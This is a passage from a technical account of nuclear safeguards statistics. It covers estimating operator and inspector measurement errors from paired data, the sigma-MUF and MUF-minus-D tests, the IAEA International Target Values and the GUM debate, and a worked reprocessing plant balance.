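Here σO and σI are the random errors of operator and inspector, and σμ is the standard deviation of the true contents. Exchanging σO and σI gives the formula for the operator, and averaging over several periods divides the result by the number of periods. In the example, the estimate of the inspector's random variance is 4.2 kg², with a standard deviation of 2.4 kg². The estimate for the operator is 0.2 kg², with a standard deviation of 1.3 kg², which makes it almost worthless.

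The last term in the brackets causes most of the operator's difficulty. Real differences between drums make a small error hard to detect, and measuring the same drums more accurately would not remove those differences. According to the manual, the estimates "may be of disappointing quality" unless measurement errors are large compared with the scatter among the items. In the manual's example, two analytical methods measure the uranium concentration in split samples from 18 containers of grinder sludge. The estimated random variances are 2.1 for titration and 4.4 for spectrophotometry, in squared percentage points. Grubbs' formula gives these estimates standard deviations of about 1.3 and 1.8, so 18 pairs are not enough to establish that titration is the better method.

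A third measurement method removes the difficulty. The true content cancels in every difference between two methods, so the random variance of method 1 is ½[Var(1 − 2) + Var(1 − 3) − Var(2 − 3)]. The manual applies this to metal turnings that three laboratories analysed for uranium. The three variances are 43.7, 12.5 and 35.8, so the first laboratory's random variance is 10.2, or a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points. However, inspections usually produce only two measurements of each item.

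### Scatter within periods and shifts between them

To find the systematic error, analysts compare the periods with each other. The technique is analysis of variance, which divides the variation in the differences d = operator − inspector into scatter within each period and shifts between periods. With g periods of n pairs,

random variance = Σ(d − mean of its period)² / (g(n − 1))

systematic variance = variance of the period means − random variance / n

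In the example, the squared deviations within the three periods add up to 8, 18 and 14. Dividing their total, 40, by 9 gives a random variance of 4.4 kg², or a standard deviation of 2.1 kg. This variance equals the sum of the operator's and inspector's random variances from Grubbs' method.

The period means are −1, 3 and 1 kg, and their variance is 4 kg². Some of this variance would arise even if neither side ever recalibrated, because the mean of four differences has a random variance of 4.4/4, or 1.1 kg². Subtracting 1.1 from 4 leaves a systematic variance of 2.9 kg², which is a standard deviation of 1.7 kg.

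Both figures combine the operator's and the inspector's errors, which is enough to compare the two sides, but calculating sigma-MUF requires the operator's errors alone. The manual's method for a single set of pairs can divide the systematic variance between the two sides only if one side's value is known, or if the two values are equal or in a known ratio. With several periods, Bonner and colleagues repeat the calculation on each side's own period averages and also subtract the variance between drums, so chance differences between the drums again affect the estimate.

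Analysis of variance also does not count a constant bias in the systematic variance, because it measures only shifts around the overall mean difference, which is 1 kg here. With only three periods, that mean has a standard deviation of about 1.2 kg, so it could easily be due to chance. If it persisted over many inspections, it would point to a lasting bias in the operator's or the inspector's measurements.

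### How far to trust the estimates

The example has twelve pairs but only three draws of the systematic error. More drums per inspection would improve the estimate of the random error, but substantially improving the estimate of the systematic error requires more inspections.

Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*, tested this by simulation. They gave the operator a random error of 1% and a systematic error of 0.1%, and the inspector 5% and 0.5%. Each of at least 100,000 runs simulated paired data from past inspections, estimated the errors, and used the estimates to plan a new inspection of 200 items of about 1 kg each. The plan had to detect a falsification of 8 kg, one significant quantity of plutonium, 95% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate.

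Given the true error sizes, the inspectors would have to measure 22 items. When the error sizes were estimated from two past periods of two pairs each, the planned number of items had a root mean square error of 12.9. Three periods of five pairs each reduced this to 8.0, and five periods of 100 pairs each, which Burr and colleagues consider unrealistically many, still left it at 6.3. The remaining error probably comes from the systematic part, because five periods provide only five draws of it. Burr and colleagues concluded that two periods of two pairs are too few, and that three to five periods of ten pairs are usually feasible.

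The same study includes real measurements on drums of uranium oxide, four in each of three inspections. In two of the inspections, the inspector's values tended to fall as the operator's rose, so the covariance was negative and Grubbs' method gave a negative variance between drums, which is impossible.

Bonner and colleagues quantified the uncertainty of the error estimates. With five periods of ten pairs, the estimate of the operator's random error had a relative standard deviation of 8 to 37%, depending on the shape of the error distribution. For the operator's systematic error, it was about 50% whatever the shape. With two periods of five pairs, it was about 50% even for the random error.

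An error of this size changes both a plant's false alarm rate and its chance of detecting a loss. The illustrative uranium plant has an estimated sigma-MUF of 104 kg, nearly all of it systematic. If its true systematic errors are 50% larger than estimated, the true sigma-MUF is 154 kg. The alarm at 172 kg then goes off by chance in about 13% of balances instead of 5%, and the plant detects a loss of 343 kg 87% of the time instead of 95%. If it raises the threshold to restore the 5% false alarm rate, the chance of detection falls to 72%.

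Some tests are less affected by poor error estimates than others. Bonner and colleagues simulated twelve monthly balances at a plant with a 40 kg inventory and 4 kg of input a month, with random and systematic errors of 1%. They simulated the removal of an amount equal to one monthly sigma-MUF in each of four consecutive months. They then varied the random error estimates by 30% and the systematic ones by 50%.

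| Test | Detection probability, errors known | 95% range, errors estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Each month's MUF separately | 0.15 | 0.09–0.41 |
| Running total of MUF | 0.50 | 0.11–0.92 |
| Page's test on adjusted MUF | 1.0 | 0.96–1.0 |

Page's test keeps a running sum of apparent losses, subtracts a fixed allowance each month, and returns to zero whenever the sum goes negative. The adjustment removes the part of each month's MUF that earlier months predict. The advantage of Page's test here depends on the plant and the pattern of loss. No test was best in all the simulated cases. When the same plant held only 4 kg of inventory, Page's test detected this loss just 18% of the time, even when the errors were known.

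The *Overview* by Burr and colleagues includes a simulated data set of three periods with ten pairs each, with true random and systematic errors of 1% each. Analysis of variance on the thirty differences estimates the random error at 0.92% and the systematic error at 0.72%. These estimates combine in quadrature to 1.16%, compared with a true value of 1.41%. An alarm limit at 1.645 times the combined estimate would flag about 9% of honestly declared items instead of 5%.

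This result is fairly typical. For data sets of this size with equal random and systematic errors, such a limit has only a 0.38 probability of keeping the false alarm rate at or below 5%. To be 99% sure of staying below 5%, the inspectors would have to raise the multiplier from 1.65 to 2.94, or to 4.23 if the systematic error is four times the random one. They would then miss more real discrepancies.

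Bonner and colleagues also describe a Bayesian alternative, which combines the data with prior knowledge, for example that the operator's random error is probably smaller than the inspector's. It prevents negative variance estimates and gives a range for each error instead of a single number. In their example, the range was wide with three periods of three pairs each and fairly narrow with ten periods of ten pairs each.

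### Testing the operator's declarations

Inspectors also use paired data to look for false entries. They test each item separately, and they test the stratum as a whole.

The item test compares the relative difference, (operator − inspector)/operator, with a limit such as three times √(δr² + δs²), where each δ² is the sum of the operator's and the inspector's. For the whole stratum, inspectors calculate the difference statistic

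D = N × average of (operator − inspector) over the n items measured

where N is the number of items in the stratum. D estimates how much the operator has overstated the total. Burr and colleagues give its variance, for errors proportional to the amount measured, as

variance of D = (N/n)δr²Σμ² + (Σμ)²δs² + ((N − n)/n)Nσμ²δs²

The sums run over the true contents μ of all N items, and σμ is their standard deviation. The last term arises because the sampled items may be larger or smaller than average, and it disappears when the inspectors measure every item. If all items are equal and total M, the formula reduces to M²(δs² + δr²/n). This is the stratum formula used for the uranium plant, except that the errors now include the inspector's and n counts only the items both sides measured.

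Suppose the operator in the drum example has 50 drums in store at the next inspection. The inspectors measure four and find that the operator's values are on average 3 kg higher than their own, so D is 150 kg. With the estimated errors, the standard deviation of D is 50 × √(4.4/4 + 2.9), or 100 kg, so a D of 150 kg is not unusual. Measuring all 50 drums would reduce the standard deviation only to 86 kg, because the systematic error would remain.

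The two tests catch different kinds of falsification. If the operator overstates every drum by 4 kg, 200 kg in all, D shifts by two standard deviations, and a test on D with a 5% false alarm rate detects this 64% of the time. The item test would flag each measured drum only about 6% of the time, because its limit is about 8 kg. If the operator instead overstates five drums by 40 kg each, the item test will almost certainly flag any of them that the inspectors measure, but a sample of four drums misses all five 65% of the time.

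Burr and colleagues make a similar comparison for 200 items, 30 of which the inspectors measure. With ten items heavily falsified, the item tests detect the falsification with a probability of 0.65 and the D test with 0.27, even though the D test's alarm limit is only one standard deviation. (Their text swaps the two numbers, but their conclusion and a recalculation both support this order.) With 30 falsified items, the D test does better, with a probability of 0.15 against 0.08 for the item tests. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* analyses the use of both tests together and reports that the IAEA's sampling plans assume only the item tests.

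Falsifying a few items also makes D more variable, because its value depends on whether the sample includes them. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* (1987), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that detection probabilities can be "far too optimistic" if analysts calculate them with the standard deviation for unfalsified data and assume a normal distribution.

### MUF minus D

Sigma-MUF describes unintentional measurement error and cannot by itself reveal false declarations. An operator who removes material and adjusts the records to match can report a MUF of zero with an ordinary sigma-MUF.

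*Nuclear material accountancy and data verification (the muf-d-problem)* describes the usual safeguard, a pair of tests. The inspectors first compare their measurements with the operator's. If they find no significant difference, they use the operator's data to test the material balance. Alternatively, they can subtract D from MUF, which replaces the operator's figures with the inspectors' estimates. For a whole balance, D is the sum of the strata's D values, each with the sign its stratum has in the balance equation.

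The IAEA manual illustrates this with a plant that starts with 1,000 units, receives 500 and ships 800, so it should end with 700. Someone removes 100 units. The results below leave out measurement error and assume that the inspectors measure everything.

| What the operator enters in the books | MUF | D | MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true closing inventory, 600 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A closing inventory of 700 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
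| Shipments 20 too high, closing inventory 30 too high | 50 | −50 | 100 |
| An opening inventory of 900, true closing inventory | 0 | −100 | 100 |

MUF − D shows the full loss each time, but only for material that the inspectors have a chance to measure. If the operator removes material before presenting the opening inventory, or hides it from the inspectors, neither MUF nor D includes it. The manual suggests comparing shippers' and receivers' figures as a further check.

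The price of relying less on the operator is usually a larger measurement error. D contains the errors of both sides, and subtracting it from MUF cancels the operator's systematic error and, when the inspectors measure every item, the random error too. If the two sides' errors are independent and the inspectors sample every stratum,

variance of (MUF − D) = variance of D − variance of MUF

For the illustrative uranium plant, suppose D has a standard deviation of 300 kg because the inspectors measure few items with portable instruments. Then MUF − D has a standard deviation of 281 kg, compared with 104 kg for MUF. If someone removes 343 kg without falsifying the records, the MUF test detects the loss 95% of the time. If false entries hide the whole loss, the MUF test raises an alarm only 5% of the time, as it does when nothing is missing. The D test detects the falsification about 31% of the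 time, and a test of MUF − D detects the loss about 34% of the time. These figures assume that the falsification is spread evenly over the items, so that the normal distribution still holds.

Repeated testing may help detect slow diversion. *International safeguards for a MOX facility*, a Los Alamos study of a plant making mixed uranium and plutonium fuel, adapts the methods for sequences of MUF to sequences of MUF − D to detect falsification that continues over many balance periods.

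False entries can also distort the error estimates. Bonner and colleagues note that Grubbs' method does not allow for falsification, so analysts should apply it only to data that show no sign of false entries. Suppose the operator in the drum example had overstated every drum by 4 kg in period 2, undetected. The mean difference for that period would be 7 kg instead of 3 kg, and the estimated systematic error would rise from 1.7 to 4.0 kg. For the store of 50 drums, the standard deviation of D would rise from 100 kg to 208 kg. Another overstatement of 4 kg per drum would then shift D by only about one standard deviation.

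## The IAEA's International Target Values

One plant rarely produces enough paired data to estimate its systematic errors, but the IAEA has data from many plants. For more than 30 years it has stored its inspectors' measurements together with the values that operators declared for the same items. It uses this database to publish International Target Values (ITVs), the error sizes to expect from each common measurement method. An analyst can use ITVs for δr and δs when a plant has too little data of its own, or compare them with the plant's actual errors.

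### What a target value means

The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists a random and a systematic standard deviation for each method, as percentages of the measured amount. Both describe a single determination, meaning one laboratory analysis of one sample or one detector measurement of one item. A typical plant laboratory, or an inspector on an ordinary inspection, should be able to achieve these values. The errors would be smaller under ideal laboratory conditions.

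The IAEA calls the target values a motivating goal and a reference for laboratories, inspectors and evaluators, and they are not legal requirements. In practice they can work much like requirements. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement commits a state to a measurement system that conforms to the latest international standards or is equivalent in quality, and Mayer, Aregbe and colleagues (2009) describe the target values as a "reasonable (minimum) requirement" for safeguards authorities. Plants may have more latitude in their choice of method. *Applicability of International and DOE Target Values to ALD Destructive Measurement Applications*, a report from the US Savannah River Site, describes the target values as a general benchmark and accepts methods with larger uncertainties in some cases.

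The IAEA's first standards of this kind were the δE values, which date from the 1970s and have not been revised since. They give one overall figure for each type of plant, so they cannot be used to judge whether a particular laboratory's plutonium analysis is good enough. In 1979 a working group of the European Safeguards Research and Development Association (ESARDA) presented a list of target values for individual methods of chemical analysis. The group revised the list several times, and the 1988 version added random errors from sampling. The first international edition, which the IAEA published in 1993, also covered weighing, volume measurement and the radiation detectors that inspectors use on whole items. Further editions followed for 2000 and 2010.

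The September 2022 edition, Revision 1.1 of the IAEA's technical report STR-368, still appears to be the latest. During its preparation, experts proposed replacing the ten-year cycle with a continuous review. Krzysztoszek, Berlizov and colleagues (2024) report in *International Target Values* that this review is now in place, with a network of more than 100 experts, and that the IAEA can change or add values as needed. An analyst who compares sigma-MUF over several years should therefore note which version of each value went into the calculation, because a revised value could change sigma-MUF even if nothing at the plant has changed.

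### How the IAEA sets a value

IAEA analysts start from the paired data. They check the records, remove outliers and apply analysis of variance to the differences between operator and inspector values. This gives initial estimates of the random and short-term systematic errors for each method.

Because the analysts remove outliers, the values describe measurements that went normally. If workers at a plant occasionally misread a scale or mislabel a sample, the plant's material balance will contain larger errors than one would calculate from the target values.

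Experts then review the initial figures. For the 2022 edition, twelve groups of specialists each covered a family of methods, and their proposals went to an online meeting in May and June 2021. The IAEA draws these experts from safeguards authorities, safeguards laboratories and the plants, so operators help set the values that inspectors may later use to judge them. However, the paired data limit how lenient the agreed values could be.

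For some methods the database holds too few pairs, so the IAEA prints a "prospective" value in blue until inspectors have collected more. Experts base this value on laboratory experiments, calculation or technical judgement. One such method is COMPUCEA, a transportable system that inspectors use to measure uranium concentration and enrichment at the plant. The experts derived its values for uranium solutions from those for solids, raising the systematic error to allow for diluting the sample and the random error to allow for fewer counts in the detector.

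Some prospective values are based on little data. The value for the Cristallini method, a newer way of sampling uranium hexafluoride, is 0.038% and is based on 16 pairs of samples, even fewer than in the inconclusive grinder sludge example. The IAEA warns that this value may change as more samples come in.

### Using the tables

Each table has a column for the random error, u(r), and one for the systematic error, u(s), which correspond to δr and δs. A third column, usually headed "ITV", gives the two combined in quadrature. The note "k=1" means that all three are single standard deviations. Laboratory certificates often quote two standard deviations (k=2), and an analyst has to halve such a figure before using it.

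The following entries are from the 2022 edition.

| Measurement | Random, % | Systematic, % | Combined, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, electronic balance up to 20 kg | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Mass, platform load cell up to 15,000 kg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Sampling of uranium oxide powder | 0.2 | not defined | – |
| Sampling of dirty uranium scrap | 10 | not defined | – |
| Uranium concentration, gravimetry | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
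| Plutonium concentration, isotope dilution in hot cells | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Enrichment of low-enriched uranium, mass spectrometry | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Enrichment of low-enriched uranium in a steel cylinder, hand-held gamma detector | 6 | 3 | 6.7 |
| Plutonium in a waste drum, neutron counting | 10 | 5 | 11.2 |

In gravimetry, the laboratory converts the sample to a pure oxide and weighs it. In isotope dilution, it adds a known amount of an unusual plutonium isotope to the sample, measures the ratio of isotopes in the mixture, and calculates how much plutonium the sample originally held. Hot cells are shielded rooms where technicians handle highly radioactive samples by remote control.

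To find the error for a whole item, the analyst combines the entries for each step. A drum of uranium powder at the illustrative plant needs a weighing on a load cell, a sample of powder and a gravimetric analysis:

δr² = 0.05² + 0.2² + 0.05² = 0.045, so δr = 0.21%

δs² = 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, so δs = 0.071%

These are the figures for powder in that plant's balance. An account of uranium-235 also includes the errors in measuring enrichment, which are a random sampling error of 0.05% and mass spectrometry errors of 0.1% random and 0.1% systematic. They raise the drum's δr only to 0.24%, but they raise δs to 0.12%. Over 100 drums the random part shrinks to 0.024% and the systematic part stays the same, so measuring enrichment increases the relative uncertainty of the total by about 70%.

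The entries also show how much the uncertainties of operators' and inspectors' measurements can differ. The illustrative plant receives 100,000 kg of uranium a year in 50 cylinders. At 4% enrichment, that contains 4,000 kg of uranium-235. If inspectors measured the enrichment of every cylinder with the hand-held detector, under one calibration, the random error of the total would be 6%/√50, or 0.85%, and the systematic error would be 3%. Combined in quadrature, these come to about 125 kg of uranium-235, well over the significant quantity of 75 kg. If they instead took samples from every cylinder and analyzed them by mass spectrometry, the combined error would be about 4 kg. Inspectors can use the hand-held detector to tell that a cylinder holds depleted uranium instead of enriched, but they need laboratory analysis to find a small discrepancy spread over all the cylinders.

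The footnotes often matter as much as the numbers because they give the conditions under which the target values apply. The values for scales assume that the item weighs at least half of the scale's capacity. Suppose a 15,000 kg scale has an error of 0.05% at 7,500 kg, or 3.75 kg. If the error is still 3.75 kg for a 1,500 kg item, it is 0.25% of the item's weight, five times the target value. Using a crane-mounted load cell outdoors can double its error. For isotope dilution in hot cells, the values rise from 0.2% to 0.3% if the laboratory dilutes the sample first.

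### Missing values

For the sampling of uranium and plutonium concentration, the tables give no systematic error for fourteen of the seventeen materials. They show an asterisk instead, which means that the IAEA has not yet defined a value. Treating the asterisk as zero makes sigma-MUF too small if the sampling method has a bias.

The target values give a random sampling error of 0.05% for uranium hexafluoride, which the illustrative plant receives, but leave the systematic sampling error undefined. The calculation for the plant set it to zero and gave a sigma-MUF of 104 kg, assuming unrelated errors. A systematic sampling error of 0.05% would raise sigma-MUF to about 115 kg. The Pacific Northwest study of 1981 assumed 0.14% for the same step, which would raise it to about 174 kg. This one undefined entry can therefore affect sigma-MUF more than all the plant's random errors combined, which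 contribute 27 kg.

In the table for measuring the mass of uranium-235 or plutonium with gamma detectors, only one of the eighteen rows has values. The empty rows include uranium stuck in ventilation and process equipment, filters, scrap drums and waste crates. Like the residues at Tokai-mura, this material is hard to measure. An analyst has to get the errors for these items from the plant's own tests or from paired data. The appendix meant to explain how to use the tables contains only the words "In preparation".

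### The dispute over a single figure

Laboratories have their own international standard for uncertainty, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM, which dates from the 1990s. Under the GUM, a laboratory writes its result y as a function of everything it depends on, such as weights, instrument readings and reference standards. It assigns an uncertainty to each input x and combines them. For independent inputs,

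u(y)² = Σ (∂y/∂x)² u(x)²

where ∂y/∂x is the change in the result for a small change in that input. The laboratory reports the result with one uncertainty, u(y) multiplied by a coverage factor, which is often 2. This procedure makes the laboratory look for every significant source of error, and it lets other laboratories compare their results.

By 2010 most safeguards laboratories had adopted the GUM. At the experts' meeting for that year's edition of the ITVs, some participants questioned why the tables gave two figures for each method. Safeguards evaluators replied that they needed both to calculate the uncertainty of a material balance. The participants agreed to keep the two columns and add a third for the combined value.

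The evaluators' point follows from the stratum formula. Suppose a plant measures 1,000 kg of plutonium in 100 equal batches and analyses each once by isotope dilution, with random and systematic errors of 0.2% each. The random error in the total is 0.2 kg and the systematic error is 2 kg, so the standard deviation is 2.0 kg. Someone who knows only the combined figure of 0.28% has to guess how much of it is random and how much is systematic. The standard deviation would be 0.28 kg if all of it were random and 2.8 kg if all of it were systematic. If 0.28 kg were used as sigma-MUF and the balance had no other errors, the alarm would go off by chance about 41% of the time instead of 5%.

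Measurements with the same combined value can also have different errors once many results are added or averaged. The tables give 0.36% both for the volume of liquid in an older accountability tank, which a reprocessing plant uses to measure its solutions, and for the ratio of plutonium-242 to plutonium-239 in high-burnup plutonium. The tank's errors are 0.3% random and 0.2% systematic, and the ratio's are 0.2% random and 0.3% systematic. After 100 measurements under one calibration, the error is 0.20% for the tank total and 0.30% for the average ratio.

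The GUM divides uncertainties into two types according to how the laboratory obtained them. Type A comes from statistical analysis of repeated measurements, and Type B comes from other information, such as a certificate, published data or expert judgement. The two types do not necessarily correspond to random and systematic errors, because an error whose uncertainty comes from a manufacturer's certificate may be the same for every sample or different for each one.

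### The reconciliation

The disagreement led to several years of joint meetings. Wuester and Norman (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards and GUM-based Measurement Uncertainty Estimation*, proposed settling the differences in vocabulary first, to make the real differences visible. They did not expect the two methods to merge, because a laboratory reports a measurement result, while a balance evaluator judges whether a discrepancy is significant. Martin and Krieger compared the mathematics for a linear calibration, in which a laboratory fits a line to readings from known standards. They found that the calibration error always has a random and a systematic component, and that the IAEA's error model already covers both.

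The fullest account is *Statistical error model-based and GUM-based analysis of measurement uncertainties in nuclear safeguards*, by Alique, Aregbe and colleagues (2022). Its eighteen authors, who include laboratory scientists, statisticians and safeguards officials, concluded that the error-model and GUM approaches are complementary and serve different purposes. They also concluded that the IAEA's analysis of paired data is mathematically equivalent to methods that laboratories already use to study repeatability and reproducibility.

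Much of the paper defines terms. The word "bias" had caused particular trouble. For an IAEA evaluator, it means a fixed error that persists over many inspections, separate from the short-term systematic error. The GUM doesn't make this distinction, because its model of a single result has no time periods or groups of measurements. A laboratory that finds a significant bias tries to remove its cause or corrects the result, and then includes the uncertainty of the correction in its single uncertainty figure. An evaluator who receives that figure still has to find out how many other results share the same correction.

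The agreement does not resolve the evaluators' objection to a single figure. A laboratory can use its own calculation to supply the missing information, by stating which inputs are common to all its results and which vary from sample to sample.

### Top-down and bottom-up estimates

The GUM is mainly a bottom-up method, in which the analyst lists the sources of error and adds them up. Analysis of paired data is top-down. It starts from the disagreement between two measurements and includes every source that contributed to it, known or not.

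A bottom-up calculation can show a laboratory which source of error to reduce. Alique and colleagues describe a workshop at a US national laboratory, where staff measured the plutonium in a storage tank with a detector placed about 76 cm away. Their procedure allowed for an error of 3 cm, or 4%, in the detector's distance from the tank. A GUM calculation, which took about half an hour, showed that this positioning error accounted for nearly 80% of the total uncertainty. Paired data would have shown that the error was large, but not what caused it.

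The bottom-up method leaves out error sources that nobody thought of, so the resulting sigma-MUF is usually too small, which leads to false alarms. To illustrate dark uncertainty, Alique and colleagues cite an earlier example in which the sigma-MUF calculated from the 2010 target values was 71 times the bottom-up one. If the larger figure were right, an alarm set from the smaller one would go off in about half of all balances. The bottom-up calculation may also have treated shared errors as independent, since averaging independent errors over 5,000 items would reduce them by the same factor.

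Top-down estimates have the opposite weakness, because they include the effects of poor work in the normal error. A plant that measures badly therefore gets a larger sigma-MUF and a higher alarm threshold. Alique and colleagues warn that an operator could deliberately worsen its measurements to conceal a diversion, and that evaluators might accept the resulting uncertainties. They recommend comparing top-down estimates with the ITVs, watching for trends and investigating any significant change.

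Of the two main inspectorates in Europe, the IAEA has traditionally relied on paired data and does not need the uncertainties that laboratories report, while the European Commission's inspectorate relies mainly on the operator's own uncertainties, after checking them. Alique and colleagues favour combining paired data with the bottom-up list. The paired data show how much error the list is missing, and the list helps to find where that error comes from.

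### When the target values replace a plant's own errors

According to Alique and colleagues, the IAEA uses target values to evaluate a material balance when it lacks enough independent data. The resulting sigma-MUF is for a typical plant and may differ considerably from that of the plant under inspection.

Suppose the illustrative uranium plant's measurement errors are half the target values, so its true sigma-MUF is 52 kg instead of 104 kg. A threshold of 86 kg would then give a 5% false alarm rate and detect a loss of 171 kg 95% of the time. But an inspectorate that uses the target values keeps the threshold at 172 kg, where it detects the same loss only about half the time. False alarms almost disappear, so neither side has an obvious reason to look for the problem. The plant's investment in better measurement therefore brings much less benefit than it could.

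The case for using the target values is stronger for a plant whose measurement errors exceed them. Suppose the illustrative plant's systematic errors are all twice the target values, and its true sigma-MUF is 203 kg. The table compares two ways of setting the threshold.

| Threshold based on | Threshold, kg | False alarm rate | Chance of detecting a 343 kg loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant's actual errors | 334 | 5% | 52% |
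| The target values | 172 | 20% | 80% |

If the alarm threshold is based on the plant's own measurement errors, the false alarm rate is normal but the chance of detecting a loss is poor. The target values give a lower threshold, at which one balance in five raises a false alarm. These false alarms are a nuisance for the operator but also a reason to improve the measurements. An inspectorate worried about deliberately poor measurement would have good reason to keep the lower threshold, at least until someone explains the larger errors.

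Laboratories face a similar comparison in proficiency tests, in which many of them analyse the same well-characterised material. In a 2011 programme run by the US New Brunswick Laboratory, 23 laboratories measured five materials, and the organisers compared the results with the reference values and the 2010 target values. These tests can show whether a laboratory's analyses are good enough, but they do not cover the plant's weighing and sampling, which also contribute to sigma-MUF.

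It can take years to establish that a plant's systematic error differs from the target value. Suppose a plant checks its measurement of uranium in cylinders against a certified standard once a year, after each recalibration, and over five years the errors have a standard deviation of 0.10%. The target value for the systematic error is 0.071%. A plant exactly on target would show a standard deviation of 0.10% or more about 9% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the plant is worse. The standard deviation would have to reach about 0.11% to be significant at the 5% level. An estimate from five yearly errors has a relative standard deviation of about 35%. If most plants are within 35% of the target value, it is a better first guess for a plant than five years of the plant's own data.

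## A large plutonium reprocessing plant

A reprocessing plant chops up spent reactor fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates out the plutonium. The Rokkasho plant in Japan has a design capacity of 800 tonnes of fuel a year. Spent fuel from most power reactors is about 1% plutonium, according to Cochran, so a plant of that size takes in roughly 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, or 1,000 significant quantities. One significant quantity is 0.1% of the plant's annual flow, less than the target value for the systematic error of several of the measurements.

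### One year's balance

Suppose a plant receives 8,000 kg of plutonium a year in 300 batches of dissolved fuel and ships the same amount as oxide powder in 1,000 cans. The operator empties the process equipment before each yearly stocktaking, so the opening and closing inventories are both zero. If the plant also produces no waste, as we assume for now, MUF is input minus product.

Each batch of dissolved fuel goes into an accountability tank, where pressure readings give its volume. Technicians draw a sample, and the laboratory measures its plutonium concentration by isotope dilution. They weigh each can of product powder and take a sample, which the laboratory analyses by titration, adding a reagent until all the plutonium has reacted. The IAEA's 2022 target values for these steps are as follows.

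| Measurement step | Random, % | Systematic, % |
|---|---|---|
| Input: tank volume | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Input: sampling | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Input: isotope dilution | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Input, combined** | **0.36** | **0.30** |
| Product: weighing | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Product: sampling | 0.1 | not defined |
| Product: titration | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| **Product, combined** | **0.18** | **0.15** |

(The operator also needs the density of the liquid. Its systematic error of 0.05% would raise the combined figure for the input only from 0.300% to 0.304%, so the example leaves it out.)

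The variance formula from the uranium plant now gives four terms. The systematic errors contribute 24 kg for the input and 12.1 kg for the product. The random errors contribute 1.7 kg for the input, after division by the square root of 300, and 0.5 kg for the product. Sigma-MUF is therefore

√(24² + 12.1² + 1.7² + 0.5²) = 26.9 kg

Random error makes up less than half a percent of the variance, so doubling the number of batches would lower sigma-MUF by less than 0.1 kg. This plant measures input and product by different methods, so their systematic errors do not cancel, even partly, as they did at the uranium plant, where one laboratory analysed both flows.

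With a 5% false alarm rate, the alarm threshold is 44 kg. A loss must reach about 89 kg (3.29 sigma), or 11 significant quantities, for the test to detect it 95% of the time. A loss of 8 kg sets off the alarm 9% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing is missing.

To detect 8 kg with 95% probability, the plant would need a sigma-MUF of 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of throughput. Every systematic error would have to shrink by a factor of 11. The systematic error of isotope dilution in a hot cell, for instance, would have to fall from 0.2% to 0.018%, slightly below the target value for weighing a can on an electronic balance.

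The difficulty comes from the plant's size. A pilot plant with the same measurement errors and a tenth of the throughput, 800 kg in 30 batches, would have a sigma-MUF of 2.7 kg. Its material balance would reveal a loss of 8 kg about 90% of the time, within the 90 to 95% range that the IAEA's advisers proposed in 1977.

### The older figure of 1%

The IAEA's current glossary still lists the δE values, the expected relative standard deviations for closing a whole material balance. The last column below shows how much material a plant could handle in one balance period before 3.29 × δE exceeded one significant quantity. The figures for the uranium plants are for low-enriched uranium, with δE applied to the uranium-235.

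| Type of plant | δE | Throughput or stock at which the detectable loss is one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 11,400 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium fabrication | 0.3% | 7,600 kg of uranium-235 |
| Plutonium fabrication | 0.5% | 490 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium reprocessing | 0.8% | 2,850 kg of uranium-235 |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1.0% | 240 kg of plutonium |
| Separate scrap storage | 4% | 61 kg of plutonium |
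| Separate waste storage | 25% | 10 kg of plutonium |

For the illustrative plant, a δE of 1% gives a sigma-MUF of 80 kg and a detectable loss of 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. Both are about three times the figures calculated from the target values.

The IAEA set the δE values in the 1970s from operating experience at each type of plant, so they reflect the instruments of that time and anything else that disturbed real balances. The calculation from target values, by contrast, combines the errors of individual measurement steps, assuming each step is carried out normally, and includes only the errors that the analyst lists.

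Less favourable assumptions close part of the gap. With an older tank and diluted samples, the systematic errors rise to 0.2% for volume and 0.3% for isotope dilution, and sigma-MUF becomes 35 kg. If 100 kg of the plutonium also leaves in liquid waste, with systematic errors of 5% in sampling and 7% in analysis, sigma-MUF rises only to 36 kg. Reaching 80 kg would take a further independent error of about 71 kg. Better measurement since the 1970s probably accounts for much of this difference, but the target values also omit some real problems, such as plutonium stuck in equipment that the operator believed was empty. The 27 kg figure is therefore best read as what a modern plant could achieve if everything went well.

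The choice matters because the IAEA says evaluators can still use δE as an overall limit for a material balance. The illustrative plant could triple its sigma-MUF and still meet that limit.

### Five yearly balances

An inspectorate can look for a slow loss by adding up the MUFs of several years, a total the IAEA calls "cumulative MUF". The standard deviation of this total depends on whether the systematic errors stay the same from year to year.

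If they do, the systematic part grows in proportion to the number of years. If the operator recalibrates everything each year, it grows only with the square root of that number.

| Yearly balances added | Same bias throughout, kg | New bias each year, kg |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 27 |
| 2 | 54 | 38 |
| 3 | 81 | 47 |
| 5 | 134 | 60 |

Over five years, the detectable loss is about 442 kg with a lasting bias and 198 kg with yearly recalibration. Someone who removes 8 kg every year takes 40 kg in total, and the test on the cumulative MUF detects this 9% of the time with a lasting bias and 16% of the time with yearly recalibration.

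A real plant would fall between the two columns, because recalibration does not affect every source of error. For example, the target value for systematic error in sampling the input reflects evaporation in the airlift, the device that draws liquid up from the tank. A new laboratory standard would not change this error. If the sampling and tank errors persist while the laboratory errors change every year, the five-year figure is about 100 kg.

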